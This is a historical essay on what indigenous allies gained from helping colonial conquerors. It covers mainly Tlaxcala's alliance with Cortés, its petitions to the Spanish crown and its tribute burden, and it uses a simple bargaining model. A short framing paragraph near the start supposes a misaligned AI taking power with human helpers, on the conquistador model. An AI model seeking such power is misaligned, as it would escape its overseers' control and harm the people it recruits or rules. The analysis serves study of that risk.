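# Bargaining power that indigenous allies won from colonial conquerors

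## Why conquerors needed local allies, and what being needed is worth in a bargain

Local people did most of the fighting, carrying and day-to-day governing in the European conquests of Mexico and India. The conquerors could not have managed without them, and gave them tax exemptions, land, offices, wages and pensions in return. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused. The questions about the helpers' bargaining power are how much they got, how long they kept it, and whether their usefulness ever restrained the people they served.

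Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards. Reinforcements brought the total who served under him to perhaps 1,300 by August 1521, when he took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers fought beside them, and some accounts put the number at the final siege as high as 200,000. Nobody counted carefully, and the largest figures are probably inflated, but by any estimate the Spaniards were a small minority of the army. Their most important ally was Tlaxcala, a city-state east of Tenochtitlan that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala briefly fought Cortés before joining him, and its leaders later maintained that he had promised them lasting privileges in return.

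The English East India Company ("the Company") was a trading corporation with a royal charter. Until the middle of the eighteenth century it was a minor power in India, and Indian armies beat it repeatedly. By 1805 it had more than 150,000 soldiers, a larger standing army than Britain's own. The great majority were sepoys, Indian infantrymen in European service. The Company had little choice but to recruit Indians, because Parliament restricted its recruiting in Britain, where the British army wanted the same men. Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, argues that the Company won by combining imported European methods with Indian manpower, animals and money, and with an old Indian tradition of soldiering for hire, rather than through those methods alone. John Malcolm, one of the Company's generals, told the governor-general in 1830 that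 the army was "our safety and our danger". In 1857 a revolt that began among the sepoys spread across northern India, and the British crown took over the government the following year.

To compare these cases, we use "ally" broadly to mean any local people, ruler or body of soldiers who served a conqueror, whether by agreement or for wages. Tlaxcala was an ally in the ordinary sense. It was a state with its own rulers, territory and foreign policy, and it entered the war as one body and looked for most of its reward afterwards. A sepoy enlisted as an individual and drew regular pay, and no treaty connected his village to the Company. Instead of a state, he had a regiment of several hundred armed men who lived together and could refuse orders together.

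Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use the conquistadors as a model of how a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might take power with human help. If it needed that help, what could the helpers demand, and could they enforce any of those demands?

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson gave the best-known general account of why empires needed local people. He presented it at an Oxford seminar in 1969 and published it in 1972 as "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism". Most theories at the time explained imperialism by causes in Europe. Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had got their way with large and varied societies in Africa and Asia, and concluded that they mostly did so through people who already had some authority there.

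Ronald Robinson was already famous for a 1953 article, written with John Gallagher, on "informal empire", the idea that Britain influenced, and at times controlled, places where it claimed no sovereignty. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, describes collaboration as the complementary concept, which explains how both formal and informal empire worked. Colonial governors and merchant houses in independent countries both had very few people of their own and needed locals to do nearly everything.

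Robinson held that colonial rule rested on neither hegemony nor control, according to Mark-Thiesen (2012) in *The "Bargain" of Collaboration*. She adds that economic power in Africa and Asia was hardly separate from political and social power, so the useful collaborators were more often ruling families and large landholders than merchants. Roberts (2022) argues in *Conflicts of Colonialism* that colonisers needed local allies partly because colonial states were too weak, and governments at home too stingy, to hold people down by force all the time. In the late 1930s, according to *Ways of the World with Sources*, French West Africa had only 385 French administrators for about 15 million people, alongside more than 50,000 African "chiefs". That is about one administrator for every 39,000 people, and 130 chiefs for every administrator.

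Robinson called the resulting arrangements "bargains of collaboration". The local party used the opportunities that colonial rule created to gain wealth, power and prestige, while the colonial state got taxes, soldiers and peace in the countryside. Because each side's needs changed, they had to keep renegotiating. The early terms could be quite favourable to the locals. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues give the example of Hyderabad, in southern India, in *Cooperation and Empire*. The first British envoys there, in the late eighteenth century, had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic forms, and the ruler would cooperate only if the British supplied him with troops against his Indian enemies.

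Allies sometimes used their bargaining power to limit what an empire did, not just to win a share of the proceeds, and those limits could harm other people under colonial rule. Britain abolished the legal status of slavery in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, in 1874, but British officials needed the political and military support of African authorities, many of whom owned slaves. Mark-Thiesen cites the historian Trevor Getz for the view that this dependence diluted the law, so that most slaves saw a gradual change in their status and few were freed outright.

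A second case is harder to interpret. In 1891 the French commander in what is now Mali made a former telegraph clerk, Mademba Sèye, king of Sansanding on the Niger, a region that had never had kings. By 1900 he was under house arrest, accused of extortion, rape and ritual murder, and a French inspector had recommended his removal. The colonial government sent him back to his kingdom with a junior official to watch him, and he reigned until he died in 1918. The French may have kept him because they needed him, but Roberts also shows that the government in Paris dreaded another colonial scandal, and fear of embarrassment would have protected Mademba even if he had been quite easy to replace. Roberts also finds that Mademba had less freedom to act as the colonial state grew stronger.

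Bührer and colleagues add two cautions. Robinson wrote mainly about elites, and so said little about clerks, porters and common soldiers. And "cooperation", the word they mostly prefer to his "collaboration", can hide exploitation if used carelessly. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to enforce it by violence, and European officials liked to collect declarations of consent that they had extorted. Neither caution refutes Robinson's theory, but they do mean that a document recording an agreement is weak evidence that the weaker party had much say in it.

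Robinson's thesis that empires needed local help, which Bührer and colleagues concede may have been something of a truism, leaves a more basic gap because it does not explain what empires had to give in return. People need water more than diamonds but pay much less for it. Working out what allies could gain from being needed takes a model of bargaining.

### A worked bargain

Suppose a conquest is worth 100 units. The conqueror attacking alone would win about one time in five, so he expects 20. The ally left to itself expects 10, which might represent a precarious independence beside a stronger enemy, roughly Tlaxcala's position in 1519. These numbers are the fallbacks, or what each party can expect without an agreement. Economists call them "outside options". Assume that the two are sure to win together.

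Neither party will knowingly accept less than its fallback. That uses up 20 + 10 = 30 of the 100 and leaves 70, the surplus that exists only because they cooperate. If they split it evenly, each gets 35 on top of its fallback. The conqueror ends up with 55 and the ally with 45. In general, the ally's share under this rule is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{value of the conquest} + \text{ally's fallback} - \text{conqueror's fallback}),$$

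which here is ½(100 + 10 − 20) = 45.

The even split is a convention. A conqueror who bargained harder and took three-quarters of the surplus would leave the ally 27.5. However the surplus is split, the ally gets more when its own fallback improves and less when the conqueror's does. Threats of violence therefore help the conqueror by worsening the ally's fallback. If he can credibly threaten to burn the ally's towns, so that refusing is worth −20 to the ally instead of 10, the ally's share under an even split drops from 45 to 30, and the conqueror gains 15 without having to carry out the threat.

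Now suppose a second people appears, equally useful and with the same fallback of 10, and the conqueror needs only one of them. If the first asks for 45, the second can offer to do the job for 44 and still come out far ahead of 10. The first can then offer 43, and the bidding continues until it nears 10, where neither gains by undercutting further. The same formula gives this result, because the conqueror's fallback in dealing with either people has risen from 20 to 90, which is what he keeps if he hires the other for 10. Although both peoples are as useful as before, the one he hires now gets almost nothing beyond its fallback.

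Suppose instead that there is only one ally, that it agrees to fight in return for 45, and that the two win the war. With the enemy gone and more ships on hand, the conqueror could now hold 90 of the 100 without help. The ally still adds something, perhaps by collecting taxes or policing the roads. But the change in the balance of power has left it with no alternative to the alliance, so its fallback is now 0. The surplus from continuing to cooperate is 10, and an even split gives the ally 5.

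| Situation | Conqueror without this ally | Ally without the conqueror | Surplus | Ally's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war, one possible ally | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 |
| Before the war, a second ally available | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After victory | 90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The ally was promised 45 and can now demand 5. The difference of 40 measures the commitment problem. Once the ally has given its help, the promise is no longer worth keeping for the conqueror, and nobody can enforce it. Even a conqueror who made the promise sincerely in 1519 may find by 1530 that he, or his successor, has no particular reason to honor it.

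The idea of a commitment problem comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is destructive and some peaceful division would usually leave both better off. He found two explanations consistent with rational leaders. Either they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly commit to keep a bargain that both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post about AI, argues that both problems, especially commitment, raise the risk of states fighting a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. Between a conqueror and his ally, the commitment problem comes from a shift in strength, because the ally's service destroys the ally's bargaining power. The better Tlaxcala fought, the sooner Cortés could do without it. The lack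 of a court to enforce the bargain is not enough to explain the problem, since plenty of agreements held without one.

An ally that foresaw all this should refuse, since staying out is worth 10 and helping is worth only 5. The conqueror would then get 20 instead of a possible 55, so he too would gain from being able to commit to his promises. Yet real allies joined in large numbers. Some surely misjudged what was coming, because nobody in Tlaxcala could have known how many Spaniards would follow the first few hundred. Others could not have got 10 by staying out, since a people that stayed out while its neighbours joined would later face the conqueror as an enemy. Allies could also gain from the conquest itself, as Tlaxcala would benefit greatly from the destruction of the Aztec state whether or not Cortés kept his word.

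Payment in advance also helps. If the conqueror paid 5 before the fighting, this ally would be no worse off for having helped, but it would need 40 up front to secure the full 45, and conquerors generally meant to pay out of the spoils. An ally is better protected when the conqueror will keep needing its help. Even if breaking his promise would save him 40, he will keep it as long as he expects future help worth more than 40 and expects to lose that help by cheating. The sepoys had an advantage here that Tlaxcala lacked, because they earned regular wages. A sepoy risked only the pay that was overdue, and if it didn't arrive he could stop work while the Company still wanted him. He faced the commitment problem with slower rewards, such as the pension he would collect when he was too old to fight.

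### Five questions for each case

The numbers are invented, and no Tlaxcalan lord or Company paymaster calculated anything like them, but they show which facts to look for.

- Could the conqueror replace the ally? In the example this alone moves the price from 45 to 10. It depends on who else was available and how long they would take to recruit or train, so the answer could change within a few years.

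- Was the ally united? One sepoy who refuses an order is a disciplinary matter. An army that refuses can withhold the whole surplus. A divided ally is worse off than a small one, because a faction that offers the same service for less is, for bargaining purposes, the second ally in the table.

- Did it have somewhere else to turn? A rival power willing to give the ally 40 would lift its share before the war from 45 to 60. Until the last decades of the eighteenth century soldiers in southern India moved fairly freely between the Company and other employers, and the Company had to recruit with that in mind.

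- Who could enforce the promise? It might be a king who wanted to keep his own conquerors in check, or a court that would hear a petition. Failing those, it was the ally itself, if it still had its weapons.

- Who within the group got the money? Managers of the Gold Coast gold mines were desperate for workers around 1900, and one might expect the shortage to have made labourers freer. They recruited through headmen, each of whom brought a gang of about 25 men from his home village or region. Mark-Thiesen found that the managers' reliance on these men strengthened the headmen's hold over their gangs and slowed the growth of free labour. The mines needed the labourers, and the headmen collected much of the benefit.

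## What Tlaxcala was promised and how it petitioned for payment

Tlaxcala's bargaining power was greatest for about a year, from the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, until he took the city in August 1521. The Tlaxcalans had joined him only after losing a war of about two weeks against the Spaniards in September 1519.

Tlaxcala's rulers disagreed about allying with Cortés. Maxixcatzin, the ruler of Ocotelulco, wanted the alliance, according to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*. Xicotencatl the Elder, ruler of Tizatlan, sided with him against his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, who commanded the warriors. Defeat was one reason to join. Guzmán Ortiz (2021), in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala*, also mentions fear after violent Spanish attacks on the population, and the attraction of strangers who offered to fight Tlaxcala's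 enemy. Cortés already had soldiers from Cempoala, near the coast, but Tlaxcala was the first really populous province on his route.

Tlaxcalan soldiers went with Cortés to Cholula, a rival city, where they helped massacre the inhabitants, and then to Tenochtitlan. When the Spaniards fled the capital, the Tlaxcalans guided the survivors back to Tlaxcala, fed them and nursed them. Cortés later admitted to the king that he had feared the Tlaxcalans would see how weak he was and kill the rest of his men. He also reported that the Aztecs sent messengers round the provinces, offering a year without tribute to anyone who would kill the Spaniards or drive them out. This offer was worth little to the Tlaxcalans, who paid the Aztecs no tribute. They stayed with Cortés, carried thirteen small warships overland to the lake around Tenochtitlan, and sent thousands of men to the siege.

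### The terms of 1520

The fullest early statement of what Cortés offered in return dates from 1565. Tlaxcala's *cabildo*, the town council that the indigenous nobles ran under Spanish supervision, drew up twenty-four questions to put to Spanish veterans of the conquest. Question 14, which Guzmán Ortiz transcribes, was about the weeks when Cortés's men were recovering in Tlaxcala. The cabildo asked the veterans whether they knew that he had made an agreement there with the lords of the four chief towns. The lords were to supply men, arms and food for the war. In the name of the emperor, Cortés promised them:

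- Cholula, and certain other towns;
- a share of whatever he conquered;
- command of the fortress he was going to build in Mexico City;
- many other liberties, and freedom for ever from tribute, the yearly payment that the crown took from its indigenous subjects.

The fortress is the odd item in the list and perhaps the shrewdest, because with a garrison in the capital, Tlaxcala could have punished the Spaniards for breaking the rest of the bargain. An ally who foresaw the commitment problem should have asked for something like it. But in 1562 the Tlaxcalans complained to the king that they had received no payment for their efforts.

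### Xicotencatl the Younger

In May 1521, as the army prepared to leave Texcoco for the siege, Cortés had Xicotencatl the Younger executed for desertion. Xicotencatl left no account. Bernal Díaz, who served under Cortés, wrote decades later that many Tlaxcalans told the Spaniards that the elder Xicotencatl had warned Cortés about his son and advised executing him. Díaz was repeating hearsay, and the story was very convenient for Cortés.

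According to Executed Today, a history website, the anthropologist Ross Hassig suspects that desertion was a pretext. Both Spaniards and indigenous soldiers regularly left the army without punishment, and Cortés may simply have wanted to be rid of a commander he still thought dangerous. The University of Texas Libraries describe Xicotencatl as unwillingly leading ten thousand men into Tenochtitlan in 1521. That is hard to reconcile with his death before the siege began, unless it refers to the men he brought as far as Texcoco. Colonial writers made him a traitor, and Mexicans since independence have made him a hero. In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig argues that both verdicts owe more to people's opinions of the conquest than to Xicotencatl's actions.

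Whichever version is right, Cortés correctly judged that he could kill the army's commander and keep the army. He could hardly have tried this ten months earlier, when he lay wounded in Tlaxcalan houses. By May 1521 he also had men from Texcoco and other towns, and Tlaxcala's leaders had been divided about the alliance from the beginning. If Díaz's story about the father is true, some of them were glad to see the son go. Because the commander left alone, Cortés could treat his departure as a matter of discipline, like the disobedience of a single sepoy.

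### Whether Cortés made the promise

No written agreement survives, and probably none ever existed. Neither Cortés nor Bernal Díaz mentions a bargain. Cortés says he asked the lords to help with the ships and they also volunteered soldiers, saying they wished to die where he died or take revenge on their enemies. His silence is weak evidence that there was no bargain. As Guzmán Ortiz points out, reporting one would have meant admitting how badly he needed help. It would also have recorded a large debt.

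The timing gives more reason to doubt Tlaxcala's claim. In July 1561 the cabildo wrote to Philip II that the crown had already freed Tlaxcala from tribute because of the blood its people had shed, but did not mention Cortés. The following March it wrote again, this time attributing the exemption to a promise Cortés had made in the king's name. This is the first known mention of the promise, some forty years after Cortés was said to have made it. He had died in 1547.

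The reported terms also kept changing. In the letter of 1562, the towns Cortés had supposedly offered were Tepeyacac, Tecama, Quauhquechollan and Izúcar. In 1565 they were Cholula and some unnamed others. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a Tlaxcalan historian writing in the 1580s, listed Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca. By 1585 the share of the conquests had become half. In a petition from the 1680s, the cabildo wrote that the lords of 1520 had turned down everything except their liberty.

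*La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (Díaz Serrano 2012) gives a possible reason the promise surfaced when it did. Royal officials had taken over the collection of tribute in the 1550s, and the crown was planning to assess people individually. The lords of the four chief towns would automatically count as nobles and pay nothing, but the rest of the Tlaxcalan elite would be put on the tax rolls with the commoners. To avoid this, they needed proof of noble service that Spanish officials would recognise, and they had hardly any. *De valerosos guerreros a notables súbditos* (Díaz Serrano 2005) calls an appeal to Cortés the perfect way out, because he had represented the crown, nothing was in writing, and Spaniards attached great value to a man's word.

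She also finds that before 1560 the cabildo had debated and organised the tribute without questioning whether Tlaxcala owed it, which is strange if its members believed Tlaxcala was permanently exempt. In question 15, the cabildo claimed that the exemption had been respected for twenty years, until the first viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, arrived. But Mendoza arrived in 1535, and Tlaxcala had been paying since the early 1520s.

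In question 14, the lords of four chief towns make the bargain together, but this too is doubtful. The first writer to name those four towns was a friar in 1540, and archaeologists now think that Tlaxcala had around twenty lordships before the conquest. The cabildo seems to have attributed its own later form of government to the Tlaxcala of 1520.

The testimony of the seventeen veterans is less useful than their number suggests. Guzmán Ortiz notes that petitioners wrote such questions in so much detail that a witness could do little except agree. The veterans were recalling a conversation from forty-five years earlier, and most of them cannot have taken part in it. They also had nothing to lose by agreeing, because most of them lived off tribute from other indigenous towns, while Tlaxcala's went to the king. Even so, Smith (2019) writes in *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala* that only a few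 conquistadors confirmed the Tlaxcalans' account of the conversation.

The crown's reply also leaves it unclear whether the promise was made. In April 1575 Philip II sent the viceroy a *cédula*, a written royal order, that included the promise in its summary of Tlaxcala's case. Guzmán Ortiz reads this as the first official acceptance that the promise was real. That reading seems too generous, because such orders normally began by restating the petitioner's claims, and this one then told the viceroy to find out what privileges Tlaxcala had and who had granted them.

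Cortés probably did promise something. In the summer of 1520 he was desperate and had nothing to lose by making a promise. In a letter of October 1524, he told the emperor that he had not handed Tlaxcala over to a Spaniard, as he had other provinces, because its people had played a large part in the conquest and he wanted them to seem to have somewhat more liberty than the rest. He seems to have felt some obligation, though a vague one. The specific terms of 1565 are harder to believe, and perpetual freedom from tribute, the clause the petitioners cared about most, is among the least credible.

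### A history written for the king

Gibson's 1953 lecture, *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, attributed Tlaxcala's success to how well it exploited its own history. Other peoples had also fought the Spaniards, lost and then joined them, and he thought that Tlaxcala's record differed from theirs only in the number of men it sent. Its envoys told Philip II how their ancestors had helped the Spaniards and, as far as Gibson could tell, left out the battles of 1519 altogether. They gave the king false information in their own interest. Gibson even called royal documents the least trustworthy sources for the history of Spanish colonisation, because the king's clerks copied what petitioners told them.

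The cabildo's minutes support his account. In November 1562 its members agreed to compile an account of Tlaxcala's services, beginning with how their fathers and grandfathers had received Cortés with love and not with war. The royal orders of 1575 and 1585 likewise describe an alliance without resistance.

It is less clear that the king was deceived. In the same letter of 1524, Cortés had told Charles V that the Tlaxcalans had first been conquered "with great effort". Royal judges in Mexico City also mentioned the resistance in their summary when they reviewed Tlaxcala's case in about 1576. Officials in Madrid could have disproved the Tlaxcalans' account from the crown's own files. Either nobody checked, or nobody thought that two weeks of fighting in 1519 mattered compared with what came afterwards.

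### How a petition worked

The Spanish crown rewarded people who asked, and asking in person worked best. The main instrument was the *probanza de méritos*, a sworn file of witness testimony about services rendered. Tlaxcala's probanza of 1565 went through these steps:

1. The cabildo gave a legal agent, Francisco de Escobar, the power to act for it.
2. On 9 July he presented a petition and the twenty-four questions to the Audiencia, the high court in Mexico City.
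3. An order in the king's name authorised the hearing.
4. Between July and October eleven veterans in Mexico City and six in Puebla gave their answers under oath.
5. A notary certified the file, which then went to the Council of the Indies, the body in Spain that advised the king on his American territories.
6. The king replied with a cédula. Tlaxcala waited ten years for it.

Because that reply was a request for more information, the cabildo produced a second, shorter probanza in 1576, with six questions and eight witnesses. It concentrated on Cortés's promises and on the privileges Tlaxcala already enjoyed. The cabildo waited another nine years for an answer.

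Envoys could speed up petitions. Historians have usually counted six Tlaxcalan missions to Spain between 1527 and 1585, but Díaz Serrano has since shown that the supposed mission of around 1550 was a series of failed attempts.

Five nobles made the first journey to court, in Cortés's party. They probably danced for Charles V at Valladolid. The empress asked the Audiencia for a report on their services, but one of the five died in Spain and the others went home without grants. The second mission, in 1534 and 1535, won Tlaxcala its first privileges. Diego Maxixcatzin, the province's governor, went with two companions. The court paid for their food, shirts, hats and shoes, and paid a Madrid merchant 21,263 maravedís for cloth and silk. A third mission was in Spain in 1541, but little is known about it.

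Tlaxcala's petitioning went badly in the 1550s. In 1550 the cabildo planned to have a friar take the emperor letters, along with artificial flowers that the nobles had made from maize leaves. In 1552 it asked the viceroy to let some nobles sail, and he apparently refused. It gave another friar gold to pay for obtaining a royal order. That summer it planned a full embassy, with a painted history of the conquest as a present. The plan is the first known reference to the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a large painted cloth showing the Tlaxcalans' baptism, their gifts to Cortés and the battles they fought beside him. Smith treats the Lienzo as a main instrument of the campaign for privileges, and its painters clearly meant it to be one. But the embassy of 1552 never left, and Díaz Serrano concludes that neither Charles V nor Philip II can have received the cloth before 1562. Philip received versions of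 its battle scenes in the 1580s, in an illustrated history by Muñoz Camargo.

Four nobles finally reached Madrid in 1562. The cabildo had borrowed 400 pesos from the nobility to fund a ten-month stay, and it expressly ruled out collecting money from commoners. When the envoys returned with a good number of privileges, the cabildo rewarded them with three days of commoners' labour to build their houses.

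The last mission, from 1583 to 1585, had one envoy for each chief town and Muñoz Camargo as interpreter. They attended the ceremony in which the kingdom swore allegiance to the future Philip III. The envoys also received personal benefits, with coats of arms for the three who had none and licences to take home up to 8,000 ducats' worth of clothes and other goods duty-free.

### What the crown granted

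Cortés made the first concession by keeping Tlaxcala out of *encomienda*, the system that gave a Spaniard the right to an indigenous community's tribute and labour. Tribute aside, the crown's main grants came later.

| Year | Grant | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Title of "Loyal City", a coat of arms, and a guarantee that the province would always belong to the crown, which ruled out encomienda | The whole province |
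| 1541 | Renewal of that guarantee | The whole province |
| 1545 | Legal recognition of the cabildo, with rules for its elections and meetings | The nobles who sat on it |
| 1563 | Title of "Very Noble and Very Loyal City", eight family coats of arms, confirmation of earlier privileges, fixed boundaries, and a ban on Spaniards interfering in local trade | The noble families, and to some extent everyone |
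| 1564 | Escape from a tax reform that the crown's inspector, Jerónimo Valderrama, was imposing | Nobles with tenants |
| 1585 | The further title of "Insigne" (distinguished) and another confirmation of earlier privileges | Mostly the nobles |

The guarantee of 1535 was very valuable because it kept settlers from living off the province. Tlaxcala's escape from Valderrama's reform in 1564 also mattered, but it mainly benefited the lords. Valderrama wanted to give the tenants of indigenous lords their own land and tax them directly for the king, which might have left them paying their lords nothing. According to Guzmán Ortiz, Tlaxcala's lords avoided this because they had envoys at court at the time. Their tenants, whose fathers had presumably done much of the fighting in 1521, therefore went on paying them rent.

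Gibson was unimpressed by the list as a whole, because many of the privileges were only honours and others were never obeyed or lasted only a short time. Tlaxcalans were supposed to be free of forced labour outside their province, yet they worked on Puebla's cathedral and in the valley of Atlixco like everyone else in the region. The crown repeatedly restricted Spanish cattle ranches in Tlaxcala, but land grants to Spaniards multiplied. In 1585 the king ordered anyone selling a ranch there to announce it publicly thirty days beforehand, in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the local language. Díaz Serrano found illegal sales by 1590.

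### Why the king listened

Charles V's promise never to give Tlaxcala away protected his revenue as well as the Tlaxcalans. A province granted in encomienda sent its tribute to a settler, who might one day defy the king, instead of to the royal treasury. The settlers wanted encomiendas that they could run as they pleased and leave to their children, and the crown would not fully agree to either. The king could not easily watch them from Madrid, and his promise kept a large population out of the control of the subjects he trusted least.

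The petitioners also gave the crown information. They complained about ranchers whose animals trampled the crops and about local officials who took bribes to ignore it, and in 1586 the king ordered the Audiencia to investigate. The local Spanish authorities had less reason to welcome these reports. Charles V ruled in 1551 that indigenous provinces could send representatives to Spain on their own business, but the envoys still needed a licence from the viceroy, whose administration they might want to complain about. In 1554 Prince Philip had to order that nobody prevent people from travelling.

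Recognising the cabildo was a cheap way to govern. The nobles kept their authority over the commoners in exchange for collecting the king's tribute. The cabildo could not meet without a Spanish official present. Friars had been advising the crown since the 1520s to leave indigenous lords in place, because the rest of the population would follow their lords into the new religion and political order.

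The crown also still needed soldiers after the fall of Tenochtitlan, so Tlaxcala kept some of its bargaining power. Tlaxcalans fought in Guatemala, Pánuco and Jalisco, and served under Viceroy Mendoza when he put down a major revolt in western Mexico in the early 1540s. As late as 1586, a viceroy addressed the cabildo as "my honoured friends" when asking for help with the fleet.

None of these reasons gave the king much cause to give up his own money. Titles and coats of arms cost him almost nothing, and the restrictions on ranching fell on the settlers, but exempting Tlaxcala from tribute would reduce his revenue. The judges of the Audiencia who considered the probanza of 1576 praised the Tlaxcalans as loyal and warlike and asked the king to do them many favours, but advised him to refuse the exemption because the province was so fertile and populous. He granted it anyway in 1585, but his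 treasury officials kept collecting tribute.

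## How Tlaxcala's tribute exemption was emptied and what survived

Philip II's treasury went on collecting 8,000 fanegas of maize a year from Tlaxcala after 1585. A fanega was about 55 litres, or roughly 40 kilos of maize. Tlaxcala had paid tribute since 1522, the year after the fall of Tenochtitlan, and Spanish officials fixed the amount around 1530. The cabildo collected the maize from commoners and was responsible to royal officials for the full amount, whatever the price of maize that year. The cabildo's minutes for 1548 record that all 8,000 fanegas were earmarked for the people of Puebla, the neighbouring Spanish city.

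The tax was bearable if enough people shared it. In 1550 the cabildo asked each commoner for half a fanega of maize, which might feed an adult for a month, or a small silver coin from anyone who had no maize. At half a fanega each, the cabildo needed 16,000 payers to fill the quota.

### The exemption of 1585

The king had not answered the veterans' testimony of 1565, so in 1567 the cabildo asked for less, complaining that officials had reassessed the tribute far too high. Philip replied in 1569 that the Tlaxcalans could commute the payment by sowing one large field in common and paying from its harvest. Guzmán Ortiz rightly takes this as proof that the cabildo could still negotiate with the king, although Philip wanted the same 8,000 fanegas from the field.

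The cabildo kept asking for full exemption. In about 1576 the Audiencia objected that such a populous province could afford to pay, but a terrible epidemic began in central Mexico that year and soon made the objection out of date.

In an order dated Barcelona, 20 May 1585, Philip gave the cabildo the grant it wanted, freeing the Tlaxcalans from all tribute for ever. The text is not entirely secure, because Guzmán Ortiz had to take it from a collection printed in the late nineteenth century. The Archive of the Indies in Seville holds a manuscript of a similar order dated one day earlier. Both orders summarise Tlaxcala's services and Cortés's promises in nearly the same words, and they differ only in the last paragraph, where Philip asks for more information about the services in the manuscript but grants the exemption in the printed version.

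It is odd for a king to ask for evidence one day and decide the case the next. The envoys, who were still in Spain, may have protested at the first order and got a better one, or a later copyist in Tlaxcala may have changed the ending in Tlaxcala's favor.

Some such grant probably existed, but its exact wording can't be relied on much. Philip was in Barcelona that month, and his treasury officials promptly ordered that the maize payment continue, which they had little reason to do unless somebody had tried to stop it. Gibson also treats the exemption as a real grant that never took effect. But when Philip wrote to the Tlaxcalans about their tribute in 1590, he recalled that Cortés had promised to free them from it and, in the passage that Guzmán Ortiz transcribes, did not mention having freed them himself. The cabildo's petition of 1624, as she quotes it, also relies on Cortés's promise,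 although a grant from the reigning king's grandfather would have been much better evidence.

Tlaxcala's exemption from tribute was easy to ignore because its maize payment had been called *reconocimiento*, "recognition", instead of tribute since 1575. When Tlaxcala became exempt from tribute, the treasury ordered it to keep paying the reconocimiento. The Tlaxcalans later conceded that they were exempt only from increases.

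The name "recognition" was ten years older than the grant, so nobody can have invented it to defeat the grant. It may well have begun as a courtesy. Tribute was the mark of a conquered people, as the cabildo wrote to the king in 1703, and Tlaxcala based its whole case on belonging among the conquerors. Officials could honour that claim by calling the payment a recognition and still collect all the maize.

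The treasury officials also had good reason to read the grant narrowly, because they had to account for the revenue and nobody in Mexico was responsible for keeping the king's promises to Tlaxcala. The cabildo could only petition the king again, and he benefited from each year of delay.

### A fixed quota and a shrinking population

As epidemics spread, the size of the quota soon mattered more than its name. In 1589, after thousands of deaths, the viceroy agreed to reduce the payment. The reduction cannot have lasted, because in 1624 the cabildo complained that its people still owed as much maize as ever. In 1590 Philip promised not to raise the reconocimiento for thirty years, but Tlaxcala's population was falling, so every death raised the survivors' share. The promise would have been valuable to a growing province, which could have spread the same total over more people.

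The freeze also failed to prevent new taxes. In 1593 the viceroy, Luis de Velasco, introduced the *servicio del tostón*, a levy named after a coin worth half a peso. Guzmán Ortiz regards this as a breach of the king's promise. The levy was formally separate from the reconocimiento, which stayed the same, so it bypassed the freeze much as the reconocimiento had bypassed the exemption. The cabildo agreed to pay it for two years, but the treasury was still collecting it thirty years later. Officials set the amount at 8,000 pesos a year, or half a peso from each of 16,000 payers.

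About six years after the levy began, the cabildo told the crown that fewer than 7,000 of those 16,000 were left. In 1623, when it asked for a new count, it argued from a figure of 7,200. Officials finished counting in 1628 and arrived at 12,060. As both quotas happened to be 8,000, the same division gives each person's share of the maize and of the money:

| Number of payers | Where the figure comes from | Maize owed by each | Money owed by each |
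|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Assessment of 1593 | 0.50 fanegas | 0.50 pesos |
| 12,060 | Official count finished in 1628 | 0.66 fanegas | 0.66 pesos |
| 7,200 | The cabildo's figure in 1623 | 1.11 fanegas | 1.11 pesos |

If the cabildo was right, a commoner in 1623 owed more than twice the maize that the cabildo had asked of a commoner in 1550, plus over a peso in coin. The cabildo had good reason to count low and the treasury to count high, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Even on the official figure, each share had risen by a third since 1593.

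A tax of half a fanega per head would have fallen with the number of payers. With 7,200 payers it would have brought in 3,600 fanegas, and the crown would have lost the other 4,400. Under the quota, the survivors had to cover that shortfall, and the nobles of the cabildo had to make them pay or make up the difference.

By 1595 Tlaxcala was among the places most in debt to the crown. Between 1597 and 1608 the authorities jailed 27 Tlaxcalan nobles and seized the property of cabildo officials to cover debts that had reached 21,599 pesos, nearly three years' worth of the tostón levy. According to Gibson, the indigenous government stopped work for many months while its officers were in prison. In 1599 the viceroy began to choose the indigenous governor, which had been the cabildo's right. Guzmán Ortiz suspects that he wanted someone who would bring in the tribute. His first appointee was later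 accused of mishandling the tribute.

In 1624 the cabildo sent Philip IV a petition that combined the old argument with the new one. It wrote that only 7,000 of the 300,000 Indians at the time of the conquest remained, and that they paid the same maize and money as before. The comparison is probably between taxpayers and a whole population, and the 300,000 is a guess, but nobody doubted that the population had collapsed. The cabildo asked the king to keep all of Cortés's promises, or at least the one about tribute. The following year Philip ordered the viceroy and the Audiencia to report on the request. The quotas did not change, and the cabildo was still petitioning in 1703.

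### Who collected and who paid

In the early seventeenth century the cabildo also tried to win exemption for the nobles alone. That attempt failed too, but it suggests what the nobles' priorities were. They had an interest in lowering the quota, since they went to prison when collections fell short. They had an equally strong interest in remaining its collectors, because collecting gave them authority over the commoners and a chance to keep something for themselves. Commoners owed dues to their own lords on top of what they owed the king. According to Guzmán Ortiz, as the noble houses became poorer, many of their members joined Spanish governors in profiting from the tribute.

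Some commoners concluded that they would do better with Spanish officials. The town of Santa Cruz sided with the Spanish governor of the province against the cabildo in a dispute over the new tax roll, and in 1626 the cabildo accused him of encouraging people there not to pay the tostón. In 1640 the authorities arrested cabildo members over missing tribute, and the officers then in charge tried to collect it twice. Several towns, including Santa Cruz, went to court over the excessive charges.

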